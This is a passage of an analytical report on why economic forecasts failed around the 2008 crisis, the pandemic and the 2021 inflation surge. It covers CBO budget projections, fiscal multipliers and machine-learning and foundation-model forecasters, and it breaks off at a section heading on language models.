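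The objection that this comparison relies on hindsight is more complicated. Hendry had explained the link between unemployment and the interest-rate gap in 2001, and he and Clements used it in a forecasting study published in 2006, so nobody invented it to fit the crisis. However, a forecaster in 2008 also had good reasons to use output growth, and couldn't have told from the earlier data which model would do better. Castle and colleagues chose to compare the two models in 2016, when it was known which had done better. They list predicting which method will work as a challenge for the future.

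The test was also easier than the one most official forecasters face. Each forecast was for only one year ahead and started from the latest data, so the VAR could take account of the Bank of England's rate cuts and bond purchases after they happened. Anyone forecasting 2012 in 2008 would have had to predict them.

The good forecast also does not prove that low interest rates saved jobs. Castle and colleagues mention other reasons for the small rise in unemployment that their models leave out: flexible pay, part-time work, self-employment and people leaving the labour force. They conclude that the many omitted influences must have roughly cancelled out, which is possible but gives a forecaster little reason to expect them to do so again.

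### From 2010 to the pandemic

Gogas (2026) ran a longer US test in *4Cast Lab*, a paper about free forecasting software. The software tuned and selected its models on monthly unemployment data from 1948 to early 2010, which included the whole rise in unemployment of 2008 and 2009. It then forecast unemployment from each month between April 2010 and August 2025 without re-estimating the models.

The software chose a linear model at every horizon, and each did worse than a no-change forecast.

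| Months ahead | No change | Selected linear model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 9% worse |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.65 | 20% worse |
| 6 | 1.71 | 2.31 | 35% worse |
| 12 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 16% worse |

The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points. They depend heavily on April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4 to 14.8 percent. For the one-month no-change forecast, that month accounts for about 86 percent of the sum of squared errors over 185 months. Without it, the root mean squared error would fall from 0.82 to about 0.31. None of the four differences in the table is statistically significant, which is unsurprising when one event affects the errors so much.

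Gogas describes April 2020 as a structural break. As this report uses the terms, it was mainly a shock, because unemployment came back down, and a no-change forecast has no special advantage after such a shock. The linear models may have lost accuracy by projecting further rises from the sudden jump, much as the Cleveland Fed's VAR did in 2009, although Gogas does not test this.

Some models built from decision trees beat the no-change forecast, by up to 19 percent at twelve months. But the software had not selected them on the earlier data, and the improvement could be due to chance after allowing for the number of models tried. A forecaster who followed the evidence available in 2010 would have picked a linear model.

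## Public finances and policy decided after the forecast

Budget forecasts depend on forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, so errors in any of these carry over into the budget forecast. Budget forecasts can also be wrong because a government changes taxes or spending after the forecast comes out. Both sources of error were present in 2008 and 2009, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

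### How a recession raises deficits and debt

Economists usually measure government debt as a share of GDP, so the debt ratio can rise without new borrowing if GDP falls. Suppose a government owes 60 percent of GDP, and forecasters expect nominal GDP (GDP in current prices, including inflation) to grow by 5 percent. The same debt would then be 60 ÷ 1.05, or 57.1 percent of GDP. If nominal GDP falls by 2 percent instead, the ratio is 60 ÷ 0.98, or 61.2 percent, about 4 percentage points higher than with the expected growth.

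A recession also adds to the debt itself by reducing tax revenue and raising spending on benefits. Economists call these changes automatic stabilizers because they support incomes without new legislation. In the invented example below, taxes are 20 percent of GDP and the recession adds 0.6 to benefit spending.

| | Forecast | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 105 | 98 |
| Tax revenue | 21 | 19.6 |
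| Spending | 21 | 21.6 |
| Deficit | 0 | 2.0 |
| Debt | 60 | 62 |
| Debt as a percentage of GDP | 57.1 | 63.3 |

The forecast of the debt ratio is 6.1 percentage points too low. About two-thirds of the error comes from the smaller GDP and a third from the extra borrowing. If GDP grows by 5 percent the next year and the budget balances, as the forecaster expected, the old forecast is still 5.8 points too low. Average growth has not changed, and a new forecast that started from 63.3 percent would be right, even though a run of errors like this looks like the result of a location shift.

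Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied the official forecasts of 33 countries. He estimated that when growth was 1 percentage point below forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. The effect in the invented example is smaller, at 0.3 percent, probably because most of Frankel's countries are European and their governments tend to collect a larger share of GDP in taxes.

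### CBO's projection for fiscal 2009

The US government's 2009 fiscal year began in October 2008, about two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. In January 2008, CBO had expected the economy to grow by 2.8 percent in 2009, with unemployment at 5.4 percent. It projected a deficit of $198 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP, according to CBO's *The Budget Outlook*. The actual deficit was $1,413 billion, according to CBO's *Changes in CBO's Baseline Projections Since January 2001* (2011). That was about 10 percent of GDP and $1,215 billion more than projected.

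The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Deficits*, written in March 2009, breaks down most of this change by cause. By then the projected deficit had reached $1,372 billion.

| Change since January 2008 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| New laws | 601 |
| Economic changes | 110 |
| Technical changes | 464 |
| Remaining gap to the actual deficit | 41 |

The new laws included the stimulus act of February 2009 ($185 billion) and the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue fund for banks and other companies ($184 billion). "Technical" covers whatever the new laws and the revised economic forecast do not explain. More than half of it, $238 billion, came from adding the housing agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the budget after the government took control of them in September 2008. The last row is a rough remainder because CBO and the Administration account for the two agencies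 differently.

The 9 percent of the error labeled economic greatly understates the effect of the recession. About half of the error is labeled as the result of new laws. CBO projected a 2009 deficit of $438 billion in September 2008 (CBO 2008) and $1,186 billion in January 2009. It attributed $362 billion of the increase to lower revenue, and only $104 billion of that lost revenue to new laws. The remaining $258 billion of lost revenue is more than twice the amount labeled economic for the whole period. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the technical changes also reflect weaker taxable income.

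Counting the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as policy may be more useful, because it was a government decision. Policy then accounts for 69 percent of the error. The rest of the technical entry probably belongs mostly with the recession, which then accounts for up to 28 percent, or $336 billion. Frankel's estimate gives a rough check on that figure. Between January 2008 and January 2009, CBO lowered its growth figures for 2008 and 2009 by a total of 5.5 percentage points, and half of that, as a share of GDP, is nearly $400 billion.

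The costs of the laws are also uncertain. CBO first estimated that TARP would cost $189 billion over several years, but by March 2011 its estimate was $19 billion. It classified the revision as a technical change and kept the original figure in the category for legislation. CBO calls its table of such changes "only a very rough approximation".

Decisions made after January 2008 account for roughly half to 70 percent of the error, depending on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are classified. But most of those decisions were responses to the crisis. A forecaster who had foreseen the crisis could also have expected some kind of rescue, though CBO's rules would have kept the rescue out of the projection.

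### Laws that a baseline leaves out

Policy decided after a forecast can make it wrong in three ways. The forecast may exclude future laws by design, the government may react to the forecast, and a new policy may change the relationships in the forecaster's model.

CBO's budget projection, like its economic forecast, assumes that laws will not change, so it is called a current-law baseline. The January 2008 edition explicitly leaves out any steps lawmakers might take to support the economy, and Congress passed a stimulus the next month. CBO describes the baseline as a benchmark for measuring the cost of proposals, and it would be less useful for that purpose if it already included the laws CBO expected Congress to pass.

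The rules for the baseline can push its errors in one direction for years. In January 2008, CBO had to assume that the spending Congress sets each year would grow only with inflation, at about 2.2 percent a year after 2009, although it had grown by 6.7 percent a year from 1997 to 2006. CBO also had to assume that large tax cuts would expire on schedule at the end of 2010. It projected a surplus of $223 billion in 2018 on those assumptions. Extending all the expiring tax provisions and indexing the alternative minimum tax for inflation would turn that surplus into a deficit of $617 billion.

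CBO's baseline projected federal debt of 22.6 percent of GDP in 2018, or 44.4 percent with the tax changes. Actual debt was about 78 percent, so the more realistic tax assumption would have removed about 22 percentage points from an error of about 55.

In an earlier projection, the effect of new laws is easier to separate from the effect of a recession. In January 2001 CBO projected a surplus of $635 billion for 2008, but the result was a deficit of $455 billion. The Congressional Research Service attributes $1,005 billion of the difference to new laws, $86 billion to technical changes and almost none to the economy. Growth averaged 3.0 percent from 2003 to 2008, close to the 3.1 percent CBO had expected.

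The January 2009 projection had the same limitation over a much shorter period. It came out just before a stimulus that was likely to cost $800 billion or more, according to The Washington Times (2009). The projected deficit for fiscal 2009 was $227 billion too low, and the stimulus act alone added an estimated $185 billion to the deficit.

To test its forecasting more fairly, CBO adds the estimated cost of later laws to its projections before comparing them with outcomes. CBO (2026) did this for projections of the coming fiscal year's deficit, covering 1985 to 2024, and found a mean absolute error of 1.1 percent of GDP. The adjusted projections overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time, so they tended to be slightly too pessimistic, even though the raw projections can look too optimistic.

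### Official optimism or an unforeseen recession?

Frankel argues that many governments' forecasts are too optimistic because good news lets them avoid painful decisions. In Frankel's data, which run to 2009, official forecasts of the budget balance (revenue minus spending) were too high by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead, so these governments expected smaller deficits than they got. Their growth forecasts were too high by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons.

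The growth errors explain most of the budget errors. Two years ahead, half of the 1.1 growth error accounts for about 0.6 of the total budget bias of 0.8. After allowing for growth, Frankel's regression leaves a bias of 0.2, which is not statistically different from zero. Three years ahead, it leaves a bias of about 0.6, but the evidence for that is weak. The main question is therefore why governments expected too much growth.

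One bad recession could produce much of this bias. For many of the European countries, the three-year forecasts cover only 2001 to 2009. Suppose a country made six such forecasts, five of them too high by 0.4 percent of GDP and the last, for 2009, too high by 7 percent. The average error would be 1.5 percent, the same as the average Frankel found. The recession also hit most of these countries at the same time, so they provide far fewer than 33 independent tests.

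Frankel's better evidence is that forecasts were too optimistic in both booms and slumps. Frankel found that for every percent by which output was above trend, two-year forecasts of the budget balance were too high by a further 0.26 percent of GDP. General optimism could explain the errors in both booms and slumps, whereas a model that always returns to trend would predict too quick a recovery from a slump but also a slowdown after a boom.

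The boom result is less convincing than it looks, though, because the forecasts made in the boom years of 2006 and 2007 are the same ones that missed the recession. If the trend was estimated from the whole sample, the collapse would also have lowered the estimated trend and made the years just before look more like a boom. Sims raised a similar problem with the trends in Stock and Watson's study.

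Evidence from the euro area is harder to explain by an unforeseen recession. Frankel cites studies with data ending in 2002 and 2004 that already found over-optimism in several countries, including Italy and Portugal. The Stability and Growth Pact also requires euro members to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, which gives their governments an obvious reason to forecast deficits under that limit. In booms, euro members' two-year budget forecasts were about twice as biased as those in the whole sample. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up, reports that most euro countries with deficits above the limit predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below it.

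Chile is Frankel's main example of a country that avoided the bias, and he credits the institutions that protect its forecasts from political pressure. But Chile depends on copper exports, and copper prices rose strongly between 2003 and 2008, so unexpectedly high copper revenue could also have made its forecasts look cautious.

Political optimism therefore seems to be a problem in the euro area, but it is a poor explanation for CBO's error in fiscal 2009. CBO is nonpartisan, private forecasters also missed the recession, and Frankel's main American example of such optimism is the White House.

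### Policy that reacts to the forecast

A forecast can lead to policies that help make it wrong, as the White House's 2001 budget forecast did. It predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over the following ten years. In Frankel's account, this was a major reason why Congress agreed to long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

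A pessimistic forecast can instead prompt policy that makes the outcome better than predicted. In January 2009, CBO published its outlook several weeks early to help the new Congress decide what to do. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that unemployment will reach 10 percent under existing policy, and Congress responds with a stimulus that keeps it to 9 percent. The forecast will look one percentage point too high, and nobody can check it directly because the policy it assumed was changed.

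The same problem affects a well-known projection from that month. Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two of Obama's economic advisers, projected that unemployment would peak at about 9 percent without a stimulus and about 8 percent with one. Congress passed a stimulus, and unemployment reached 10 percent. This outcome is compatible with the stimulus having had very different effects, so it does not prove critics' claim that the stimulus failed.

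| Peak without the stimulus | Effect of the stimulus | Peak with the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | −1 | 10 |
| 12 | −2 | 10 |

If unemployment would have peaked at 11 percent without the stimulus, Romer and Bernstein were right about the stimulus and wrong only about the recession. If it would have peaked at 10 percent, the stimulus did not lower the peak. The forecast error is two points in every row of the table.

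Other evidence suggests that their path without a stimulus was too low. Unemployment had already passed 8 percent in February 2009, the month Obama signed the act. According to the Congressional Research Service, CBO expected less than a quarter of the act's ten-year cost to arise by the end of that September. Federal Reserve policymakers also underestimated unemployment that January, and the first official figures greatly understated the fall in output. This evidence makes the first row of the table unlikely, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is correct.

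### When a policy changes the model's relationships

A forecaster who knows what policy a government will adopt can still misjudge the policy's effects. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships in a forecasting model partly reflect the policies in force when the data were collected. People make decisions based on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change their behaviour and therefore those relationships. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

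If households spent 80 cents of every extra dollar after permanent tax cuts, a model estimated on those cuts would predict $80 billion of spending from a one-off rebate of $100 billion. But households know that the rebate will not be repeated, so they might spend only $30 billion. The forecast would then be $50 billion too high, even though the 80-cent estimate was correct for permanent tax cuts.

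In Clements and Hendry's theory, a wrong slope coefficient makes forecast errors larger without biasing them, provided the variables start from their averages. Large fiscal programmes break that condition. If most European governments cut their deficits together, fiscal policy is tighter than average in all those countries. A model that underestimates how much the cuts reduce growth will then overestimate growth in almost all of them.

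There was good reason to expect such a mistake after 2008. The fiscal multiplier is the change in output caused by a one-unit change in government spending or taxes. A central bank can normally keep the multiplier small by cutting interest rates to soften the effect of spending cuts. When rates are near zero, it has little room to cut them, and the same spending cuts may reduce output by more than they did in the past.

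Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested this idea on forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where both worked. Their main sample covers up to 28 European countries, and the regression is:

growth forecast error = α + β × planned fiscal tightening + ε

The growth error covers two years. Planned tightening is the forecast improvement, as a percentage of potential GDP, in the government's structural balance, which is its budget balance with the effects of the business cycle removed. The constant α captures errors common to all the countries, such as those caused by a recession that nobody expected. The forecasters knew about the planned tightening, so if they judged its effect correctly, it should not predict their errors and β should be zero.

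For 2010–11, β was 1.1, meaning that for every 1 percent of GDP of planned tightening, growth over two years was 1.1 percentage points lower than forecast. Blanchard and Leigh's published coefficient is negative because they subtract the forecast from the outcome. They concluded that the forecasters had substantially underestimated the multiplier. If the forecasters had assumed a multiplier of 0.5, for example, the true multiplier would have been about 1.6.

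An error of that size would also upset a plan to reduce debt. Suppose a government with debt at 100 percent of GDP plans to tighten by 3 percent of GDP, and output ends up 3.3 percent below forecast. The lower GDP alone adds 3.4 percentage points to the debt ratio. On Frankel's estimate, the budget balance is also worse than planned by about 1.6 percent of GDP. Together these would leave the debt ratio about 5 points above forecast.

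### The OECD's objections and later estimates

Comparing countries avoids the main problem with judging Romer and Bernstein's projection, but it creates another. The countries that planned the largest cuts were often those in the deepest trouble, so their growth could have fallen short of forecasts for reasons other than the cuts.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed its own forecasts in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*. It found little evidence that underestimating the effect of budget cuts had contributed much to the errors in the recovery. Its forecasters had repeatedly assumed that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth was weaker than forecast in European countries where bond spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with a safer borrower, were higher than they had assumed.

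The OECD also suggested that Blanchard and Leigh's result depended on including Greece. One extreme country can easily have this effect in a small sample. Suppose 25 countries plan to tighten by an average of 1 percent of GDP, with a standard deviation of 1, and their growth errors average zero and are unrelated to the cuts. Adding one country with cuts of 8 percent of GDP and a growth error of 8 points would raise β from zero to about 0.75.

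The evidence on bond spreads is inconclusive, however. If cuts damaged growth more than expected, investors might have become more worried about the government's debt and demanded higher interest. Higher spreads would then be partly a result of the underestimated multiplier. The OECD also studied its own forecasts, which may have used different assumptions from the IMF's.

Möhlmann and Suyker (2015) of CPB, a Dutch economic research agency, repeated the regression with later growth data and added two periods. The table shows both sets of estimates with their signs reversed and standard errors in brackets.

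| Forecast period | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.70 (0.19) | 0.67 (0.21) |
| 2010–11 | 1.10 (0.26) | 1.31 (0.44) |
| 2011–12 | 0.47 (0.45) | 0.48 (0.54) |
| 2012–13 | 0.36 (0.15) | 0.50 (0.29) |
| 2013–14 | – | −0.09 (0.28) |
| 2014–15 | – | −0.04 (0.93) |
| 2009–13 together | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.75 (0.22) |
| 2011–15 together | – | 0.32 (0.26) |

The early result still held with the revised data, but the estimates for 2013–14 and 2014–15 were close to zero. The 2014–15 estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with almost any value. For 2012–13, Blanchard and Leigh had used the IMF's October 2012 predictions instead of actual outcomes, which Möhlmann and Suyker call premature. With actual data, the estimate is larger but less certain.

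The regression coefficient, β, measures how far forecasters misjudged the multiplier, so it can be near zero even when the multiplier is large. If forecasters raised their assumed multiplier from 0.5 to 1.6 and the true one stayed at 1.6, β would fall from 1.1 to zero. Blanchard and Leigh had already suggested that forecasters were learning and that multipliers might also have become smaller.

Möhlmann and Suyker point out that output in the euro area was almost as far below its potential during the debt crisis of 2012–13 as in 2009. If a weak economy always meant a surprisingly large multiplier, the multiplier should have stayed large in 2012–13. They conclude that the evidence for larger multipliers is much stronger for the 2009 crisis than for the later one. In their VoxEU summary, they add that comparisons with pre-crisis multipliers assume that central banks still respond in a similar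 way. That assumption was questionable with interest rates near zero.

The early estimates support the view that forecasters misjudged the effect of budget cuts, but they do not reliably measure the size of the error. The new data resolve the complaint that the result came from provisional growth figures, but not the objection about Greece, which Möhlmann and Suyker kept in the sample.

### Tariffs in fiscal 2025

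CBO's baseline also holds most administrative policy fixed, so a president can make it out of date without any new law. In June 2024, CBO projected that customs duties would bring in $76 billion in fiscal 2025. The Administration began raising tariffs in February 2025, and the duties brought in $195 billion that fiscal year. CBO attributes nearly all of the difference to the higher tariffs. Even its January 2025 projection used the tariffs in force on January 17, three days before the new president took office.

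CBO adjusts its projections for later laws but usually counts the effects of unexpected administrative decisions as forecast errors, because those effects are hard to separate from other influences. For 2025 it also calculated the errors without customs duties. The figures are in billions of dollars, and a positive error means that CBO projected too large a deficit.

| Projection | Error with customs duties | Error without customs duties |
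|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 214 | 95 |
| January 2025 | 101 | −13 |

Removing customs duties eliminates more than half of the June error and nearly all of the January one. This correction is rough because tariffs also affect income and corporate taxes. The remaining January error in the deficit is small only because two larger errors nearly cancelled out. Revenue excluding customs duties was $89 billion higher than CBO had projected, and spending was $102 billion higher.

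## Can a flexible model forecast a break it has never seen?

Most of the models described so far are linear. If a 1-point rise in one variable lowers another by half a point, a 4-point rise lowers it by 2 points, in calm times and in crises. Real economies may not behave that way. A bank that absorbs small losses may stop lending after large ones. Machine-learning methods can fit nonlinear relationships like this without the forecaster specifying their shape in advance, so they might seem better suited to an economy that is about to change.

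### Neural networks and the 2008 crisis

In *Macroeconomic forecasting and sovereign risk assessment using deep learning techniques*, Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea. They trained neural networks on monthly US data from 1973 to 2005, before the crisis, and tested them on data from 2006 to 2018. The networks forecast nine series, including changes in the 10-year Treasury yield, changes in unemployment, and government debt as a share of GDP.

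The rival method was Bayesian model averaging, which is useful when a forecaster does not know which variables belong in an equation. Three candidate variables allow eight possible equations, from one with none of them to one with all three. The method weights each equation by how well it fits past data, with a penalty for extra variables, and averages their forecasts using those weights. Petropoulos and colleagues used the values of all nine series one and two years earlier. Those 18 values alone allow 262,144 equations, so their software sampled from them. Every equation was linear, and each series had its own set of equations.

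A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units that each calculate a weighted sum. The most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.1 points for every 1 percent fall in house prices but does not respond when they rise. A single ReLU can represent this exactly, while a linear equation must use the same slope whether prices rise or fall.

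One of the three networks was an ordinary ReLU network. The other two were Bayesian, so they estimated a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. One of these also used ReLUs, and the other used "local winner-takes-all" (LWTA) units, which are arranged in small groups where only one unit passes on its value. Each network forecast all nine series at once.

In the static test, Petropoulos and colleagues estimated every model once, on data to 2005. In the rolling test, they re-estimated each month and forecast one month ahead. The table gives mean squared errors for averaging and for the network that did best overall in each test.

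| Series | Static: averaging | Static: Bayesian LWTA | Rolling: averaging | Rolling: Bayesian ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year yield (change) | 13.31 | 1.08 | 3.34 | 0.50 |
| Unemployment (change) | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| GDP growth | 8.80 | 6.58 | 2.59 | 0.48 |
| Inflation | 6.73 | 5.51 | 3.07 | 2.96 |
| House price growth | 79.14 | 28.56 | 18.02 | 15.50 |
| Share price growth | 472.83 | 171.01 | 203.02 | 151.93 |
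| Export growth | 159.57 | 93.70 | 72.56 | 87.93 |
| Government debt (% of GDP) | 13.30 | 18.57 | 6.98 | 2.26 |
| Government spending (% of GDP) | 14.20 | 2.32 | 14.40 | 0.40 |

Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that the networks clearly outperform averaging, and in these columns the networks usually do. But averaging had the smallest error for exports in the rolling test, so the claim that the Bayesian networks did best on every series there is wrong.

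### Known bank lending and a weak benchmark

The models' inputs included the growth of bank deposits, commercial loans and loans between banks in the month being forecast. A model forecasting March 2009 therefore received bank lending figures for March 2009, when the banking crisis was the main thing a forecaster needed to know about. The forecasts are thus partly conditional on data a real forecaster would not have had, and their errors are probably smaller than a real forecaster's would have been. The ranking of the two methods may still be fair, because both had the same advantage.

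The comparison also lacks a no-change forecast, which matters most for the yield, where the networks' advantage looks largest. Monthly data from the St. Louis Fed allow a rough check, assuming that the target was the yearly change in percentage points. Forecasting each month that the yield would equal its level a year earlier would have given a mean squared error of about 0.5, less than half that of the best network in the static test and about the same as that of the best network in the rolling test. The rolling test would also have allowed a forecast that repeated the previous month's yearly change, with an error below 0.1.

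So the networks won by a wide margin on yields because the averaging method failed. Its static error of 13.31 corresponds to a typical miss of 3.6 points, for a variable that never changed by more than about 1.7 points in a year during the test. A linear equation can fail like this when an input moves far outside its past range, because the equation multiplies the extreme value by the old coefficient. The unemployment results are better evidence for the networks. A forecast of no change over the year would have had an error of about 1.5, against 0.87 for the LWTA network, though the network also used the bank figures.

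The best network also differed between the tests. A forecaster who chose the LWTA network for its static results would have done worse than averaging on four of the nine series in the rolling test. The network's error on yields rose from 1.08 to 1.44, although it had more data. The 4Cast Lab study of unemployment forecasts had a similar problem, since the models that did best were not the ones that had looked best on its earlier data.

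Petropoulos and colleagues credit the networks' success to the use of links between variables in the same period. Their test cannot show this, because the networks differed from averaging in several ways. A VAR, which is linear but models all the variables together, would have helped to separate the benefit of joint modelling from the benefit of flexibility.

They also say that the networks "overshoot" on debt and government spending, apparently meaning that the forecasts swing too far in either direction, and attribute this to political decisions during the crisis. This is plausible for debt, since decisions made after the forecast accounted for at least half of CBO's deficit error in fiscal 2009. But falling GDP also raises the debt ratio, and after 2008 the ratio climbed far above anything in the training data. The test does not separate these causes. The spending errors need less explanation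 because all three networks had much smaller errors than averaging did.

### What a network can learn from data without a crisis

Suppose house prices never fell in the training data for the earlier example. The unit that responds to falling prices would always have produced zero, so any coefficient on it, whether 0, 0.1 or 0.5, would fit the data equally well. The network would still give a forecast when prices fell. That forecast would depend on the random starting weights, the penalty on large weights and other design choices, because the data contain no evidence about the effect of falling prices.

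Methods based on decision trees have a different limit. A standard tree sorts past observations into groups and forecasts the average outcome in the group that best matches current conditions. Its forecast can't be higher than the highest outcome in its training data, so a tree trained on debt ratios of up to 65 percent can't forecast a ratio of 100 percent.

A location shift can bias a network's forecasts even if the network has learned the old relationships correctly, as happened with the yield model whose estimates were exactly right. If a variable's average changes for a reason that the inputs do not reflect, estimating those relationships better will not reduce the bias. A flexible model can still help if some input gives early warning of the shift, but only if the training data contain a similar episode from which it can learn the connection. It can also adjust quickly once the shift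 has begun. The inflation of 2021 tested both possibilities, because the United States had experienced a comparable episode in the 1970s.

### The inflation surge of 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93 percent in 2021. The median forecast in that February's Survey of Professional Forecasters was about 2.5 percent. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines what various models would have predicted in December 2020, using only the data available then.

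His benchmark was an autoregression with an extra term for the latest surprise, estimated on monthly data from 1960. He compared it with three more flexible approaches. One switched between a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, and another let its coefficients change over time. The third used about 128 economic series and averaged five machine-learning methods, including a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

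He also tried simple models that relied more on the 1970s. One was the benchmark re-estimated on data from 1973 to 1980 alone. Another gave more weight to months when oil prices had been growing about as fast as in December 2020. A third added the benchmark's errors from 1978 and early 1979 to its forecasts for 2021.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average error | Mean absolute monthly error |
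|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, all data | 3.52 | −3.4 | 3.5 |
| Two regimes | 3.29 | −3.6 | 3.8 |
| Changing coefficients | 1.73 | −5.2 | 5.3 |
| Machine-learning average | 3.00 | −3.9 | 4.2 |
| Benchmark, 1973–80 only | 6.19 | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| Benchmark, weighted by oil prices | 7.82 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Benchmark plus errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

All three flexible approaches did worse than the benchmark. The model with changing coefficients did worst because it had adapted to the low inflation of 2020. The two-regime model put almost no probability on the high-inflation regime because the latest inflation figures showed no sign of it. Stevanović concludes that the main problem was the mix of years in the sample rather than the form of the model.

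The benchmark's coefficients support him. In the full sample its intercept is 0.49 and its persistence is 0.86, which imply a long-run average of 0.49 ÷ (1 − 0.86), or 3.5 percent. The 1973–80 estimates are 0.83 and 0.90, which imply 8.3 percent. Those eight years make up only 13 percent of the full sample, so the full-sample estimates mostly reflect the quieter decades.

The machine-learning result is troubling for flexible methods because their training data included the 1970s, so they could in principle have learned that inflation behaves differently after a supply shock. But one decade with two oil shocks provides very few examples, especially for a method that has to select from 128 series and their past values. When Stevanović updated the data month by month, the machine-learning forecasts for the next few months began to rise in May 2021, but they still showed inflation returning rapidly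 to its old rate.

The models based on the 1970s worked because a person judged the 1970s to be the right comparison. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible in December 2020, when supply chains were under extreme pressure, oil prices were recovering and policy was loose. He says he made a similar forecast in May 2021, which makes it less likely that he chose the comparison in hindsight. He tried 56 versions of the 1970s sample, and 34 gave forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. He also used the approach to forecast the 1979 surge and came within half a percentage point of the outcome.

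Two successes cannot show how often the approach would give false alarms. Oil prices also rose steeply in 2010, and a forecaster who had used the 1970s as a guide then would have predicted far too much inflation. The forecast of 6.83 percent was close on average largely because misses in opposite directions cancelled out, such as 4.9 points too high for August and 6.9 points too low for October. Its mean absolute error was only about a fifth smaller than the benchmark's. The oil-weighted model's forecasts were also heading for a long-run average of about 14 percent, so they would soon have been much too high.

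### Adapting once the shock arrives

A forecaster who can't recognise a break in advance can still switch to a better method once it begins. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic way to do this for UK inflation. Their data contain tens of thousands of individual price quotes a month from 1996 to 2024. For each of 11 categories of goods and services, they calculated the share of prices that had not changed and the spread of the changes in the rest. They then used boosted decision trees to forecast inflation up to 24 months ahead.

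Before 2020 these forecasts were worse at every horizon than those of a standard model that used only past inflation. After 2020 they were better at nearly every horizon, with the largest gains at long ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that individual prices matter most after large shocks, when the overall inflation rate shows less of what firms are doing. The useful information came from the size of the price changes and the time of year, while the share of prices that changed added almost nothing.

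Nobody could have known in 2019 which method would soon be better, so Chen and colleagues combined three forecasts with an algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever has recently done best. The algorithm keeps every forecast's weight above zero so that a forecast can regain weight if its performance improves. The combination did about as well as the standard model before 2020, and its mean absolute error was smaller than the standard model's at all 24 horizons afterwards.

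The algorithm reacts late because it can shift weight to a forecast only after that forecast has performed better. Suppose a forecast starts with 5 percent of the weight, its rival has the other 95 percent, and each month of better performance doubles its weight relative to the rival's. It needs five good months to get more than half. For forecasts made a year ahead, the first of those good results arrives only a year after the shock. In Chen and colleagues' test, the weight on the forecast from individual prices peaked in 2023, after UK inflation had peaked in October 2022. The gains after 2020 come from one inflationary episode, so a different forecast might do better after another kind of shock.

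### Foundation models and leaked outcomes

The newest approach uses data from other fields to try to make up for the shortage of past crises. A time-series foundation model is a large network that its developers train once, on millions or billions of observations of such things as electricity use, traffic, weather and sales. A forecaster can then give it the history of a new series and get a forecast without estimating anything. Perhaps training on sudden drops in one field helps a model forecast sudden drops in another.

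An early evaluation, *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), used several such models to forecast growth in GDP and in three broad industry groups. Versions of one model, Moirai, beat a no-change forecast and a standard statistical model at several horizons. The foundation models held up fairly well through the pandemic, but small, consistent biases remained after the shock.

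Results like these are hard to interpret because the training data may include the outcomes being forecast. Moirai's listed training data include many of the US economic series that researchers later asked it to forecast, so a test on 2008 may use a model already trained on data from 2008. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage from a second, in which the training data include revised statistics that forecasters did not have at the time. The second kind matters for 2008 because the first official figures greatly understated the fall in output.

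The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a prominent example in March 2026. Its researchers trained Moirai further on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies. The BIS's article on the result, *BISTRO* (2026), reports that the model "correctly anticipates the persistence of the inflation wave" of 2021. The longer technical paper, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues' *Introducing BISTRO* (2026), acknowledges that this period was in the training data.

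Even so, the model missed the start of the surge. In March 2021 it forecast that inflation would settle towards 2 percent, as the simpler models did. Its June forecast was the first to show more persistent inflation, after prices had begun to rise quickly.

Koyuncu and colleagues argue that the model had not memorised the outcome, because otherwise it would have reproduced the surge exactly. They had also trained it on monthly inflation and tested it on yearly inflation, and its monthly forecasts differed clearly from what happened. This is good evidence against exact memorisation. But a model could learn from the data that high inflation tended to last in 2021 and 2022 without memorising any one series. Inflation rose in many countries at once, so removing the US figures would still have left much of that pattern in the training data.

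Their main tests are cleaner, because they excluded the test years 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onwards from training. The model's unemployment forecasts had smaller errors than a first-order autoregression in 24 of 26 countries at three months ahead, but in only 13 at twelve months. However, the model that forecast 2005 had been trained on data from 2008 and later, which no forecaster had in 2005. None of the four test periods includes the start of the financial crisis, the pandemic or the inflation surge.

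### Language models with assigned memories

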